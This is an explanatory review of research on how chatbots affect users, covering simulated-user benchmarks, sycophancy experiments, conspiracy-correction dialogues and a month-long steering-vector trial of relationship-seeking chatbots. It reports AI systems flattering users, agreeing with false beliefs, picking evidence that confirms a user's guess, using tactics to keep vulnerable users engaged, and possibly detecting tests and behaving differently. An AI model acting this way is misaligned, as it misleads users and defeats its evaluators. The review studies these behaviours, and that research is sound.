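The 969 messages test only the first reply. To test later ones, Huang and colleagues added 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable and a later one wasn't. At each turn, the model under test read the conversation so far and wrote its own reply. Grok-4.7 broke at least one rule in 39% of these conversations, compared with 32% of the opening messages, partly because it wrote several replies per conversation and could break a rule in any of them. However, the user was responding to a different model, as with any pasted-in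 history.

For most models, first replies predicted later ones reasonably well. The rankings based on first replies and on longer conversations had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order. But Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth place to 14th, mainly because it flattered users and imitated casual human speech far more often in the longer conversations.

The 229 longer conversations are not public, which also helps with the problem of companies training their models to pass a test. The opening messages have been public since May 2026. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September, did best on each set, so their improvement is unlikely to come only from training on the published messages.

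### How a user's feelings and history change the reply

Simulated users also have to reveal the sorts of things that real users do. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) wrote 368 single prompts covering 31 behaviours associated with companionship. The four models they tested invited companionship much more often than they set boundaries. In a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Persona-Aware Boundary-Setting and Companionship-Reinforcing Behaviour in LLM Companions*, van der Velden (2026) paired prompts from this set with one of seven user profiles. Two newer models used more tactics to keep the vulnerable users talking, but set no more boundaries with them. The study was small and relied on an LLM judge, so the result needs repeating.

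There is stronger evidence that a user's mood can affect a model's accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models from 2024 on real chatbot replies rewritten in a warmer style. They then asked the original and warm versions questions with checkable answers, including questions about medicine and conspiracy theories. The warm versions' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. When the message also expressed sadness, the gap grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

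The warm models were also more sycophantic. When the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, the gap between the warm and original models was 11 points. In one example, a user who has been feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

Retraining of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Those versions mostly did as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth caused the damage. On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as before, except for the smallest model on one test. A developer who relied on those tests, or whose simulated users were never sad, would have seen almost nothing wrong.

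A single sad message is a poor simulation of a user who has confided in a chatbot for weeks. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) studied whether a user's earlier disclosures affect the chatbot's reply when the latest message is equally personal. They defined four depths of disclosure, from public facts about oneself to emotional vulnerability, and had a language model play users who followed set paths through them, such as opening up gradually or being deeply personal from the start. Each of the 42 personas had three conversations on every path.

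Models could respond differently to equally personal messages depending on the earlier conversation, especially in whether they accepted or challenged the user's framing of the problem. The differences tracked how much deep disclosure the user had made so far, not a single vulnerable moment or the order of topics. They shrank when the user went back to small talk, but most were still detectable four turns later. This is direct evidence that tests that start every conversation afresh can misrepresent how a chatbot treats someone it has been talking to for a while.

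Kwok and colleagues also compared the models with people who had given emotional support in recorded conversations. For several behaviours, the models differed from these people most consistently when the user stepped back from personal talk, rather than when the user opened up. Most tests concentrate on the moment of greatest distress, so they may miss what happens when a user tries to change the subject.

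### How unlike people simulated users are

Most simulated users are AI assistants playing the role of a user, and their training as assistants makes them poor at it. They write complete, orderly messages and go along with suggestions, while real users leave things out, repeat themselves, change what they want and stop replying.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a model to play the user instead. They took 343,951 real conversations from WildChat and had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted. Their model, UserLM-8b, learned to predict the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to predict when the user would leave. They measured its success partly by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each step:

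perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of log *P*(token) over all *N* tokens)

Here a token is a word or part of a word, and *P* is the probability the model gave to the token the person wrote. On conversations from a different collection, UserLM-8b scored 7.4, where lower is better. An ordinary assistant of the same size scored 36.3, and a smaller assistant from the same family imitated users better than the larger one, scoring 20.8.

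Other measures also showed differences between simulated and real users. Software for detecting AI-written text gave real users' messages an average 90% chance of being human-written, compared with 80% for UserLM-8b and 3% for GPT-4o playing a user. GPT-4o also hardly ever ended a conversation where the real person had. These results cast doubt on human impressions as a check of realism. ImpactBench's reviewers rated 81.4% of sampled conversations as somewhat or very realistic, and crowdworkers gave AnthroBench's simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for being humanlike. However, a message can look plausible to a reader and still differ systematically from what people write. If software can detect the difference, a capable chatbot may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

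The choice of simulated user can greatly change the result. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of coding and mathematics problems when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic. They may be right, but no people took part in that comparison, so it can't show which score is more realistic.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, did bring in people. They had 451 participants play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and 31 language models play the same customers with the same AI agent. For each habit, such as politeness, they compared the model's level *M* with the human level *H*:

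similarity = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

If people apologised in 10% of their messages and a simulated user did so in 30%, the similarity score would be 50. The team averaged such scores with measures of whether the agent succeeded as often with simulated users as with people, and whether simulated users rated the agent as people did. On the resulting 100-point index, one group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another, while the best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

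The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people would push back. The agent therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. UserLM-8b scored 62.0, below GPT-4o's 71.2, although its reactions to errors were closer to people's. Training on real chats evidently does not make a model realistic in every setting. Neither study tested companionship, and the people in Zhou and colleagues' study were also playing a role.

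Simulated users were also poor at reporting how an interaction felt. GPT-5.1 overrated how humanlike the agent was by 55% of the rating scale. There is little reason, then, to trust a simulated user's answer about whether it felt less lonely after a conversation.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) argues, by contrast, that simulated users can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in multi-turn tests. The percentages from these tests are unreliable and could be too low or too high, since a simulated user that is too agreeable may hide faults and one told to make the chatbot fail may exaggerate them. Comparisons between models seem more reliable. In EUDAIMONIA, models' scores on real messages and on rewritten ones had a correlation of 0.92. It is therefore easier to justify using simulated users to find faults and compare versions of a chatbot than to estimate how many people will encounter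 a fault.

### Simulating weeks of use

None of these tests comes close to simulating the woman's sixty evenings. The simulated user never comes back the next day to a chatbot that remembers their last conversation. ImpactBench's conversations stop at six turns, and those in AnthroBench's published results stop at five. Kwok and colleagues control what the user has disclosed, but only within one conversation, and their simulated user is given only the six most recent turns.

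Huang and colleagues note that OpenAI and others have reported that harmful social behaviour becomes more common as a conversation grows. ImpactBench's developers plan much longer tests. Their submission form already has a field for what the chatbot has learned about the user in earlier conversations, which an evaluator could use to imitate memory. But they tested models through companies' APIs, and the consumer products may add memory, safeguards and instructions that could change the results.

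Engineers could build a longer simulation with existing tools. A program could run sixty conversations in a row, save notes after each one and tell both models that a day has passed. This would be a good way to test whether a chatbot with memory grows more affectionate or more agreeable towards the same user. The evaluator could keep the user's character fixed and track any changes in the chatbot.

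A simulation can show how a chatbot affects its user only if someone has first measured that effect in real people. The simulated woman would need a rule for how she changes between evenings, such as how much less likely she is to ring her sister after a comforting conversation, or how much more certain she becomes when the chatbot agrees with her. If the evaluator writes the rule, sixty rounds of simulation will only reproduce the evaluator's assumption. If a language model improvises it, the result will reflect what that model learned from text about how lonely people behave.

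## Single-session experiments with people

Only studies of real people can provide that measurement, and the quickest kind is a randomised trial with a single conversation. Participants usually talk to one of two versions of a chatbot for ten or twenty minutes, then all answer the same questions.

Random assignment makes single-session experiments a good way to establish AI's immediate effects on people. They are especially useful for studying beliefs and judgement, since people can change their minds in a few minutes.

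The result depends on version B as much as on version A. If people who hear "you were right" end up more confident than people who hear "you were wrong", the first reply may have raised confidence, the second may have lowered it, or both may have happened. Researchers have compared sycophantic chatbots with both disapproving and neutral ones, and the two comparisons measure different effects.

### Advice about a quarrel

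Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots side with the user. They took 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other members vote on whether the writer was at fault. The vote had gone against the writer in every post, but eleven language models still endorsed the writer's behaviour 51% of the time on average.

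The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum. They read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or, like the forum, disapproved. Then they rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they would be to repair things, for example by apologising. In the first experiment, people who read the approving reply rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right and 1.45 points less willing to make repairs than those who read the disapproving one. In the second, the differences were 1.53 and 1.03 points.

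In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they steered people towards ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, partly to avoid distressing them. The sycophantic chatbot approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Its users rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the other group did (roughly 5.2 against 4.2) and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. These effects are smaller than those for imagined disputes, perhaps because people know far more about their own quarrels than a chatbot does.

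Participants also wrote a letter to the other person. Among those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Writing a letter is closer to actual behaviour than giving a rating, but writing one for a researcher is still very different from apologising in person.

In the second experiment, half the participants believed that a person had written the reply, and the others were told that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less and thought it was of lower quality, but it shifted their judgement just as much. A chatbot that reliably discloses that it is an AI may still have this effect on its users.

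People rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. This is another reason not to use people's ratings of a chatbot to measure how it affects them. These findings are weaker evidence for the "dependence" in the paper's title, because saying you would use a chatbot again is very different from feeling distressed when you can't, and people also plan to return to services that are good for them.

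Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them for approval. The experiments therefore had no neutral condition, so we can't tell how much of each gap came from the approving chatbot and how much from the disapproving one. Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral chatbot in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic version neither blamed the other person more nor considered that person's perspective less than users of the neutral version. Blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that disapproval accounts for part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found.

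It is also hard to call the change in the live chat a harm, because nobody knew who had been at fault in the real disputes, whereas the imagined ones could be judged against the forum's verdict. The approving chatbot may have encouraged some people to excuse bad behaviour, and the disapproving one may have talked others out of a fair view of what had happened. The live chat is strong evidence that a chatbot can change how people judge their own conflicts, but it is easier to study whether a chatbot makes their judgement worse by using questions that have a right answer.

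### Evidence chosen to fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used such a question, adapted from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6, guess what rule the sequence follows, and rate from 0 to 100 how likely their guess is to be correct. A chatbot then shows them a second sequence and later a third, and they guess and rate again each time. The rule is that all three numbers are even.

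A natural first guess is "even numbers that go up by two". If the chatbot next shows 8-10-12, the guess looks more likely, but if it shows 2-8-14, that rules the guess out. Both sequences follow the true rule, so the chatbot can mislead people without showing them anything false.

The mathematics starts with a perfectly rational learner who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. Write *h* for a possible rule, *d* for a new sequence and *p*(*h*) for how strongly the learner believes in *h* before seeing it. Afterwards, the belief is:

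*p*(*h* | *d*) = *p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*) / *p*(*d*)

Here *p*(*d* | *h*) is the probability of seeing that sequence if the rule is *h*, and *p*(*d*) is the sum of *p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*) over all the rules the learner is considering. An unbiased chatbot ignores the learner's guess and picks sequences at random from those that follow the true rule. Over many sequences, the true rule predicts them better than any rival, so the learner becomes increasingly confident in it.

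A sycophantic chatbot picks a sequence that fits the learner's stated guess, *h*\*. The learner doesn't know this and updates as if the sequence were independent evidence. Suppose people state each guess as often as they believe in it, so that someone who is 80% sure of a rule has an 80% chance of naming it. Then the overall chance that the chatbot shows sequence *d* is the sum of *p*(*d* | *h*\*) × *p*(*h*\*) over all possible guesses. This is the same sum as *p*(*d*), so the two cancel when we average over every sequence the learner might see:

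average of *p*(*h* | *d*) = sum over *d* of [*p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*) / *p*(*d*)] × *p*(*d*) = *p*(*h*)

Across a population of learners, average belief in each rule, including the true one, does not change. But each learner who sticks to a guess keeps receiving evidence that fits it and growing more confident in it.

In an invented example, 100 people consider only two rules. Each thinks there is an 80% chance that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" and a 20% chance that it is "any even numbers", which is the truth. One in ten even-number sequences happens to go up by two. Eighty people state the narrow rule, the chatbot shows them a sequence that goes up by two, and their belief in the narrow rule rises from 80% to almost 98%. The other 20 state the true rule. The chatbot shows 18 of them a sequence that doesn't go up by two, so they become certain of the true rule. It shows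 the other two a sequence that does, so they become almost 98% sure of the narrow rule. Nearly everyone is now surer, yet average belief in the true rule is still 20%. An unbiased chatbot would have raised it to about 90% with a single sequence.

This argument depends on people mistaking selected evidence for independent evidence, but not on their being vain or wanting to be right. A rational learner who knew how the chatbot picked its sequences would ignore them.

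Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people, using GPT-5.1 with different instructions. When it showed random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points between the first guess and the last. When it chose sequences that fitted the person's guess, 8.4% found the rule and confidence rose by 9.5 points. GPT-5.1 with no instructions about choosing sequences had much the same effect as the version told to confirm people's guesses. Of the people who used it, 5.9% found the rule, and confidence rose by 5.4 points.

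The results for confidence are clearer than those for discovery. When the chatbot deliberately chose sequences that contradicted the guess, confidence fell by 20.6 points, but only 14.1% of people found the rule, and chance could explain the difference from 8.4%. People who received random sequences were also more likely to drop out, with 16.1% giving no final rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Drop-out alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 29.5% to 5.9%. Still, most people who saw random sequences never found the rule, and they mainly learned that their first guess had been wrong.

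In another condition, the chatbot had instructions to make users feel intelligent and correct, but none about which sequences to show. Of these users, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. The choice of examples may therefore matter more than the compliments, and an LLM judge that checks only for praise or explicit agreement could miss it.

The puzzle is abstract and participants had little at stake, so the results may not apply to the woman who writes about her partner every night. Her position is worse in one respect, because all her chatbot's information about her partner comes from her, while a chatbot in the puzzle could draw on unbiased evidence. Her chatbot could still ask how her partner might describe the same evening. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective.

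### Dialogue that corrects a false belief

A chatbot can also present evidence the user would not have looked for. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A language model summarised the belief in one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory, answering each person's reasons, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later.

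*Science*, which published both this paper and the one on sycophancy, later warned readers about the conspiracy data. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two errors: the analysis did not apply the screening rules as the paper described them, and faulty code had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses. Belief still fell by about 20%, and the reduction still lasted two months.

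The finding also held up in *Just the Facts* (2026), where Costello, Pennycook and Rand repeated the procedure in experiments with 2,193 people and removed possible causes one at a time. With GPT-5.2, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a drop of 1.4 points in the control group. Most people still believed the theory afterwards, but 23% of those who had started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it.

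Most of the effect came from facts and reasoning. GPT-4 lowered belief by 10.9 points in the full treatment, but by only 3.8 when it had to persuade people without evidence or argument. Calling the conversation a debate, warning people that the AI would try to change their minds, and roughly halving the length of its replies made no detectable difference. These comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so some of these changes may still have a small effect.

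A single message tailored to the person's reasons had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. A study in which people read one reply may therefore capture most of the effect of a longer exchange when the aim is to correct a specific false belief. This may not be true of effects that depend on feeling understood.

The method has also worked in more politically charged cases. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tried it on 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had occurred in the 2020 American presidential election. Their confidence in those claims fell more than it did among people who only read that the claim was incorrect. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested it on Americans in the days after the attempt to assassinate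 Donald Trump in July 2024, when conspiracy theories about the shooting were just forming. The effect doesn't seem to depend on special respect for machines. In an experiment with 955 people reported in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, it also occurred when people thought the AI was human.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that models can also persuade people of falsehoods. An evaluator studying how a chatbot affects people's beliefs therefore has to check what evidence it gives them, as well as how persuasive it is.

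### Support from a chatbot and from other people

Ibrahim and colleagues ran several experiments on what people expect from a chatbot and from those close to them. In Study 1, 228 Americans described a situation they wanted advice on and rated how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They rated understanding and care as much more important when they came from a person (*d* = 0.77), and likewise recognition of their strengths (*d* = 0.64). They rated practical advice as about equally important from either.

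In Study 2, another 391 people discussed their situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one scored higher on understanding and care (*d* = 0.54) and on recognition of strengths (*d* = 0.73), the kinds of support that people in Study 1 had wanted mainly from other people. It scored no higher on practical advice.

Study 3 tested whether this changes how people feel about confiding in somebody else. Before talking to the chatbot, each of 592 participants named a friend, partner or relative they would normally ask for advice. Afterwards, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to have to work harder to make that person understand them (*d* = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26).

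The first of these effects is small and imprecisely estimated. With 592 people, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.02 and 0.34, so it may be close to zero. The second could be good or bad, because someone who has talked enough may feel relieved and ready to act, or may skip a conversation in which a friend would have told them something they needed to hear. Both effects are on what participants expected, and nobody checked how the conversation with the friend went or whether it took place.

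In Study 5, 500 participants had three short turns with each of three unlabelled chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral, and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Those who did tended to say that it had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, rather than that its advice was the most useful. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

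A company that lets users choose their chatbot's style should therefore expect many of them to choose agreement. But almost half of the participants wanted a different style even after only three turns, which are hardly enough to learn whether a chatbot that challenges them gives good advice or is just tiresome.

### What people did in the following weeks

All the main results from Cheng and colleagues and from these four studies come from questions that people answered in the same sitting. Researchers can also follow up later. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. About 95% of the participants answered more questions two to three weeks later.

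Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, which suggests that people readily report having followed advice of some kind. The difference of 16 percentage points is better evidence of the chatbot's influence than the 75.6%, but it also relies on self-reports. When GPT-4o had information about the person's circumstances, 77.7% said they followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. A chatbot that stores months of conversations has far more information about a person than a questionnaire provides.

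Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the AI's advice. That might be reasonable if the advice was good, and most of it seems to have been harmless. A second model, trained on ratings from clinicians, career coaches and counsellors, screened every reply and replaced any that looked harmful. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen a potentially harmful reply. Few users of commercial products have had exactly this protection, so the experiment can't establish that following unfiltered advice is safe.

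The advice did not improve people's well-being compared with a chat about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, including measures of mood, anxiety and depression, into one score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group, perhaps because thinking about a problem is less pleasant than thinking about a hobby. Two to three weeks later, the groups no longer differed. Because every group used a chatbot, it is unclear whether either conversation was better than none.

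People who followed the advice did report greater improvements in well-being than people who didn't. But this was equally true of the hobby group, and people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

The team also counted how many people got worse. Roughly 6 to 8% of each group moved into the range that suggests clinical depression or anxiety, regardless of which conversation they had. Without a control group, someone could easily have blamed the chatbot's advice for all of these cases.

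The follow-up makes this experiment longitudinal, but it still tests the lasting effect of one conversation. Someone who talks to a chatbot for 20 minutes and then doesn't use it for three weeks has a very different experience from someone who goes back to it every evening.

### After the first conversation

The effect of sixty conversations can't be estimated by multiplying the effect of one. If every conversation made people feel another 1.04 points more in the right, the ratings in the live-chat experiment would have passed the top of the seven-point scale after two more. The effect of each new conversation must shrink at some point, and it might reverse.

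One reason is habituation, in which people respond less to something as they get used to it. The praise that pleases the woman on the first evening may bore her by the tenth, and she may start to discount it once she notices that the chatbot agrees with everything. A single session ends before this can happen, so it may overstate an effect. Kirk and colleagues found that the extra appeal of their relationship-seeking chatbots faded over a month.

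Single-session experiments could also understate AI's effects because they leave out attachment. Participants mostly met a chatbot that a researcher had assigned to them, and knew that they would probably never talk to it again. They had no shared history or routine with it, so they lost nothing when the session ended. Advice from a companion that someone has confided in for a year may carry more weight, but researchers can't tell how much more from a one-off conversation. They also can't measure distress at losing a relationship before one has formed. Some people have reportedly become deluded over very long conversations, so a twenty-minute chat may also miss the worst outcomes.

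Effects on other relationships also take time, and they depend on people who aren't in the experiment. Suppose that after an evening with an agreeable chatbot, the woman expects her sister to be hard work. If she rings anyway and her sister is kind and funny, the expectation may be gone by the next day. If she puts off the call, her sister may ring less often in return, and then the expectation starts to come true. In either case, she would have given the same answers on a questionnaire straight after talking to the chatbot.

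## Trials lasting weeks that vary how the AI behaves

Researchers can only watch habituation and attachment develop if people talk to a chatbot more than once. Four teams have run large randomised trials, lasting from five days to four weeks, in which different groups talked to chatbots that behaved differently. The most detailed is the British trial by Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user, much as a drug trial varies the dose.

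### How a steering vector sets the dose

Researchers usually change a chatbot's behaviour with a written instruction, such as "be warm and friendly". This works badly in a month-long trial because it is hard to say how much warmer "very friendly" is than "friendly", and because a participant can undo the treatment by asking the chatbot to talk differently. Kirk and colleagues instead used a steering vector, which changes the model's internal calculations.

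A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and the next layer works from that list. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Adding it to the activations pushes the model towards a trait, and subtracting it pushes the model away:

*a*′ = *a* + *λv*

Here *a* stands for the activations at one layer, *v* for the steering vector and *λ* (lambda) for the dose. At *λ* = 0 the model behaves as usual. Suppose the activations are just two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5, and the vector is 0.2 and −0.1. A dose of 0.5 changes the activations to 1.1 and 0.45, and a dose of −1 to 0.8 and 0.6. The later layers then compute the reply from the changed numbers.

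To find the right vector, the team had language models write about 16,000 training examples. Each paired a reply that sought a relationship with one that avoided it. For any reply *r*, the vector's effect is:

*g*(*r*) = log [*P*(*r* with the vector) / *P*(*r* without it)]

Training looked for the vector that maximised the average of:

log *σ*(*β* × *d* × [*g*(seeking reply) − *g*(avoiding reply)])

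The function *σ* converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β*, set at 0.1, controls how far the model may move from its normal behaviour. The training procedure sets *d* to +1 or −1 at random so that one vector can push the model in either direction. When *d* is +1, the procedure adds the vector and favours vectors that make the seeking reply more likely; when *d* is −1, it subtracts the vector and favours those that make the avoiding reply more likely.

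The method requires access to a model's activations, so the team used Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. They trained 32 vectors on two sizes of the model and chose one for layer 31 of the larger, because it changed behaviour strongly without making the text incoherent.

The vector gave finer control than prompts. Each one-unit increase in the vector's dose raised an LLM judge's score for relationship-seeking by 2.39 points on a 10-point scale, compared with 1.83 for equivalent prompts given to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o. The vector was also harder to override. When a simulated user asked the chatbot to change its style halfway through a conversation, prompted models shifted by about four points and the steered model by less than a quarter of a point. In a calibration study, 297 people perceived the chatbot as steadily more relationship-seeking as the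 dose rose.

Still, the vector changed sycophancy as well as sociability. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The trial only used doses between −1 and 1, so its groups differed by less than this, but the relationship-seeking chatbots were probably also more agreeable. Some of the effects described below may come from that agreeableness rather than from jokes or claimed feelings.

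### Twenty versions of one chatbot

Kirk and colleagues used five doses, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5. At the high end, the chatbot joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and told users about itself, while at the low end it was cold and formal. The team also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal matters or British policy, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. This made 20 combinations, and about 400 people received each dose.

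Participants rated their chatbot after each weekday conversation and answered questions about attachment on Fridays. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and returned about a month later. Both groups came from the same pool of recruits, but the team didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, and people who complete a month of daily conversations may differ from those who talk to a chatbot once. Comparisons between the month-long and single-session groups are therefore correlational, unlike the causal comparisons between doses within each study.

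For the main comparison, the team averaged the results for the two positive doses and subtracted the average for the two negative ones. The effects below are therefore differences between a chatbot made warmer than usual and one made colder than usual, not between a warm chatbot and an ordinary one.

### Liking and wanting

In addiction research, "liking" is the pleasure an experience gives and "wanting" is the drive to seek it again. They usually go together, but people can want something without liking it much. Some people keep using a drug they enjoy less and less. A milder example is opening a social media app several times a day without much enjoying it. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same split in how people responded to chatbots.

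They measured liking by asking people to rate how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Over the whole month, relationship-seeking versions scored 7.4 points higher for engagement and 5.4 higher for likeability on 100-point scales, but they were no more helpful. Their engagement advantage fell from 11 points to 4 over the month. Habituation explains only about half of that fall, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions dropped by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the colder versions rose by 0.19. A company that chose between these chatbots on first impressions would overestimate the warm one's appeal and miss that people were coming to like the colder one.

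The main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each Friday, people rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Ratings were 6.0 points higher on average among people using relationship-seeking versions. Distress rose in every group, by about 1.9 points per week, and somewhat faster at higher doses. Meanwhile, ratings of feeling understood by the chatbot fell by 1.7 points per week, and also fell faster at higher doses.

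This is decent evidence that liking and wanting diverged, but distress rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The rise may have been a reaction to the ending more than a sign of steadily growing attachment, so it would be unwise to assume that distress would keep rising in a second or third month. The question is also an imperfect measure of wanting, because people feel sad when something they enjoy ends. A more direct measure would be how often people open the chatbot when nobody is paying them to, which researchers can't observe when participants follow a fixed daily schedule.

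People's intentions to seek AI companionship offer some further support. At the end of the month, those who had used relationship-seeking versions rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek it in future. In the single-session study, the dose made no significant difference to these intentions a month later.

The topic of conversation sometimes mattered more than how relationship-seeking the chatbot was. Discussing emotional matters raised reliance on the chatbot by 8.6 points compared with discussing policy, while relationship-seeking raised it by 2.7. The team measured reliance by asking people whether they wished they could consult the chatbot between sessions and whether they had used its advice or information. The gap between topics grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. If everyone had discussed policy, the trial would have found much less reliance on the same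 chatbots.

### The strongest dose was not the most appealing

Engagement, attachment, demand for future companionship and seeing the chatbot as a friend all peaked at a dose of 0.5. At 1, people liked the chatbot less and became less attached to it than at 0.5. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the theory that people feel uneasy about robots that look almost human. Users may find it hard to believe a chatbot that claims a childhood and gushes about its feelings.

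A trial that compared only a dose of 0 with a dose of 1 would have underestimated how attached people can become to a model in between. The team estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like a dose of about 0.3, close to where attachment peaked. Some newer models may behave like a different dose, since the EUDAIMONIA results show large changes in how readily chatbots present themselves as people.

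### Saying goodbye

Questionnaires depend on people reporting their feelings accurately, so Kirk and colleagues added a test of behaviour. After the last task, they told participants that the servers would shut down. People could have a farewell conversation with their chatbot or finish at once. The pay was the same either way, so any time spent on a farewell was unpaid.

44% chose to say goodbye. Their average separation distress was 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who left, which suggests that the choice was related to attachment. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. Halving the odds for 44% gives a rate of about 28%, so the probability was less than twice as high. Because this comparison is between the two studies, it doesn't prove that the month of conversation caused the difference.

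Goodbyes were most common at 0.5, as with the other signs of attachment, but they were also common at −1, the coldest dose. Relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions therefore had similar rates on average. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% at other doses. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity, or because they hoped for a friendlier ending than they got. The goodbye test is a useful check on the questionnaires, but it measures more than attachment.

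### One extra person in 23

Kirk and colleagues also fitted trend lines to each person's liking and wanting, because an average can hide differences between people. Both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% came to want it more but like it less, a pattern the researchers call a dependency profile.

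They then calculated the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology. It is how many people have to be exposed to a risk for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

Roughly 25% of people who used relationship-seeking versions had the profile, compared with roughly 21% of those who used relationship-avoiding ones. That difference of 4.3 percentage points amounts to one additional person with the profile for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version. The difference was larger, about 9 points or one additional person in every 11, between people who discussed emotional matters with a relationship-seeking chatbot and people who discussed policy with a cold one.

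The estimated number needed to harm of 23 is uncertain. Kirk and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and its *p*-value of 0.025 implies a conventional 95% range for the effect from about zero to almost 9 percentage points. The data are therefore consistent with a number needed to harm of 12 and, barely, with no harm. The result for the combined treatment is statistically stronger.

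"Harm" may also be too strong. The profile depends only on whether each line slopes up or down, so a person could fit it after very small changes and without any trouble in daily life. Relationship-seeking chatbots also started with higher ratings, which left more room for liking to fall. Someone who loved the chatbot on the first day, still found it pleasant on the last, and was a little sad to lose it would count as showing signs of dependency.

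### No gain in psychosocial health

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection, which the team combined into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Relationship-seeking versions made no detectable difference to either score. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (plausible range −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These ranges rule out even what researchers call a small effect, at least on average and over four weeks.

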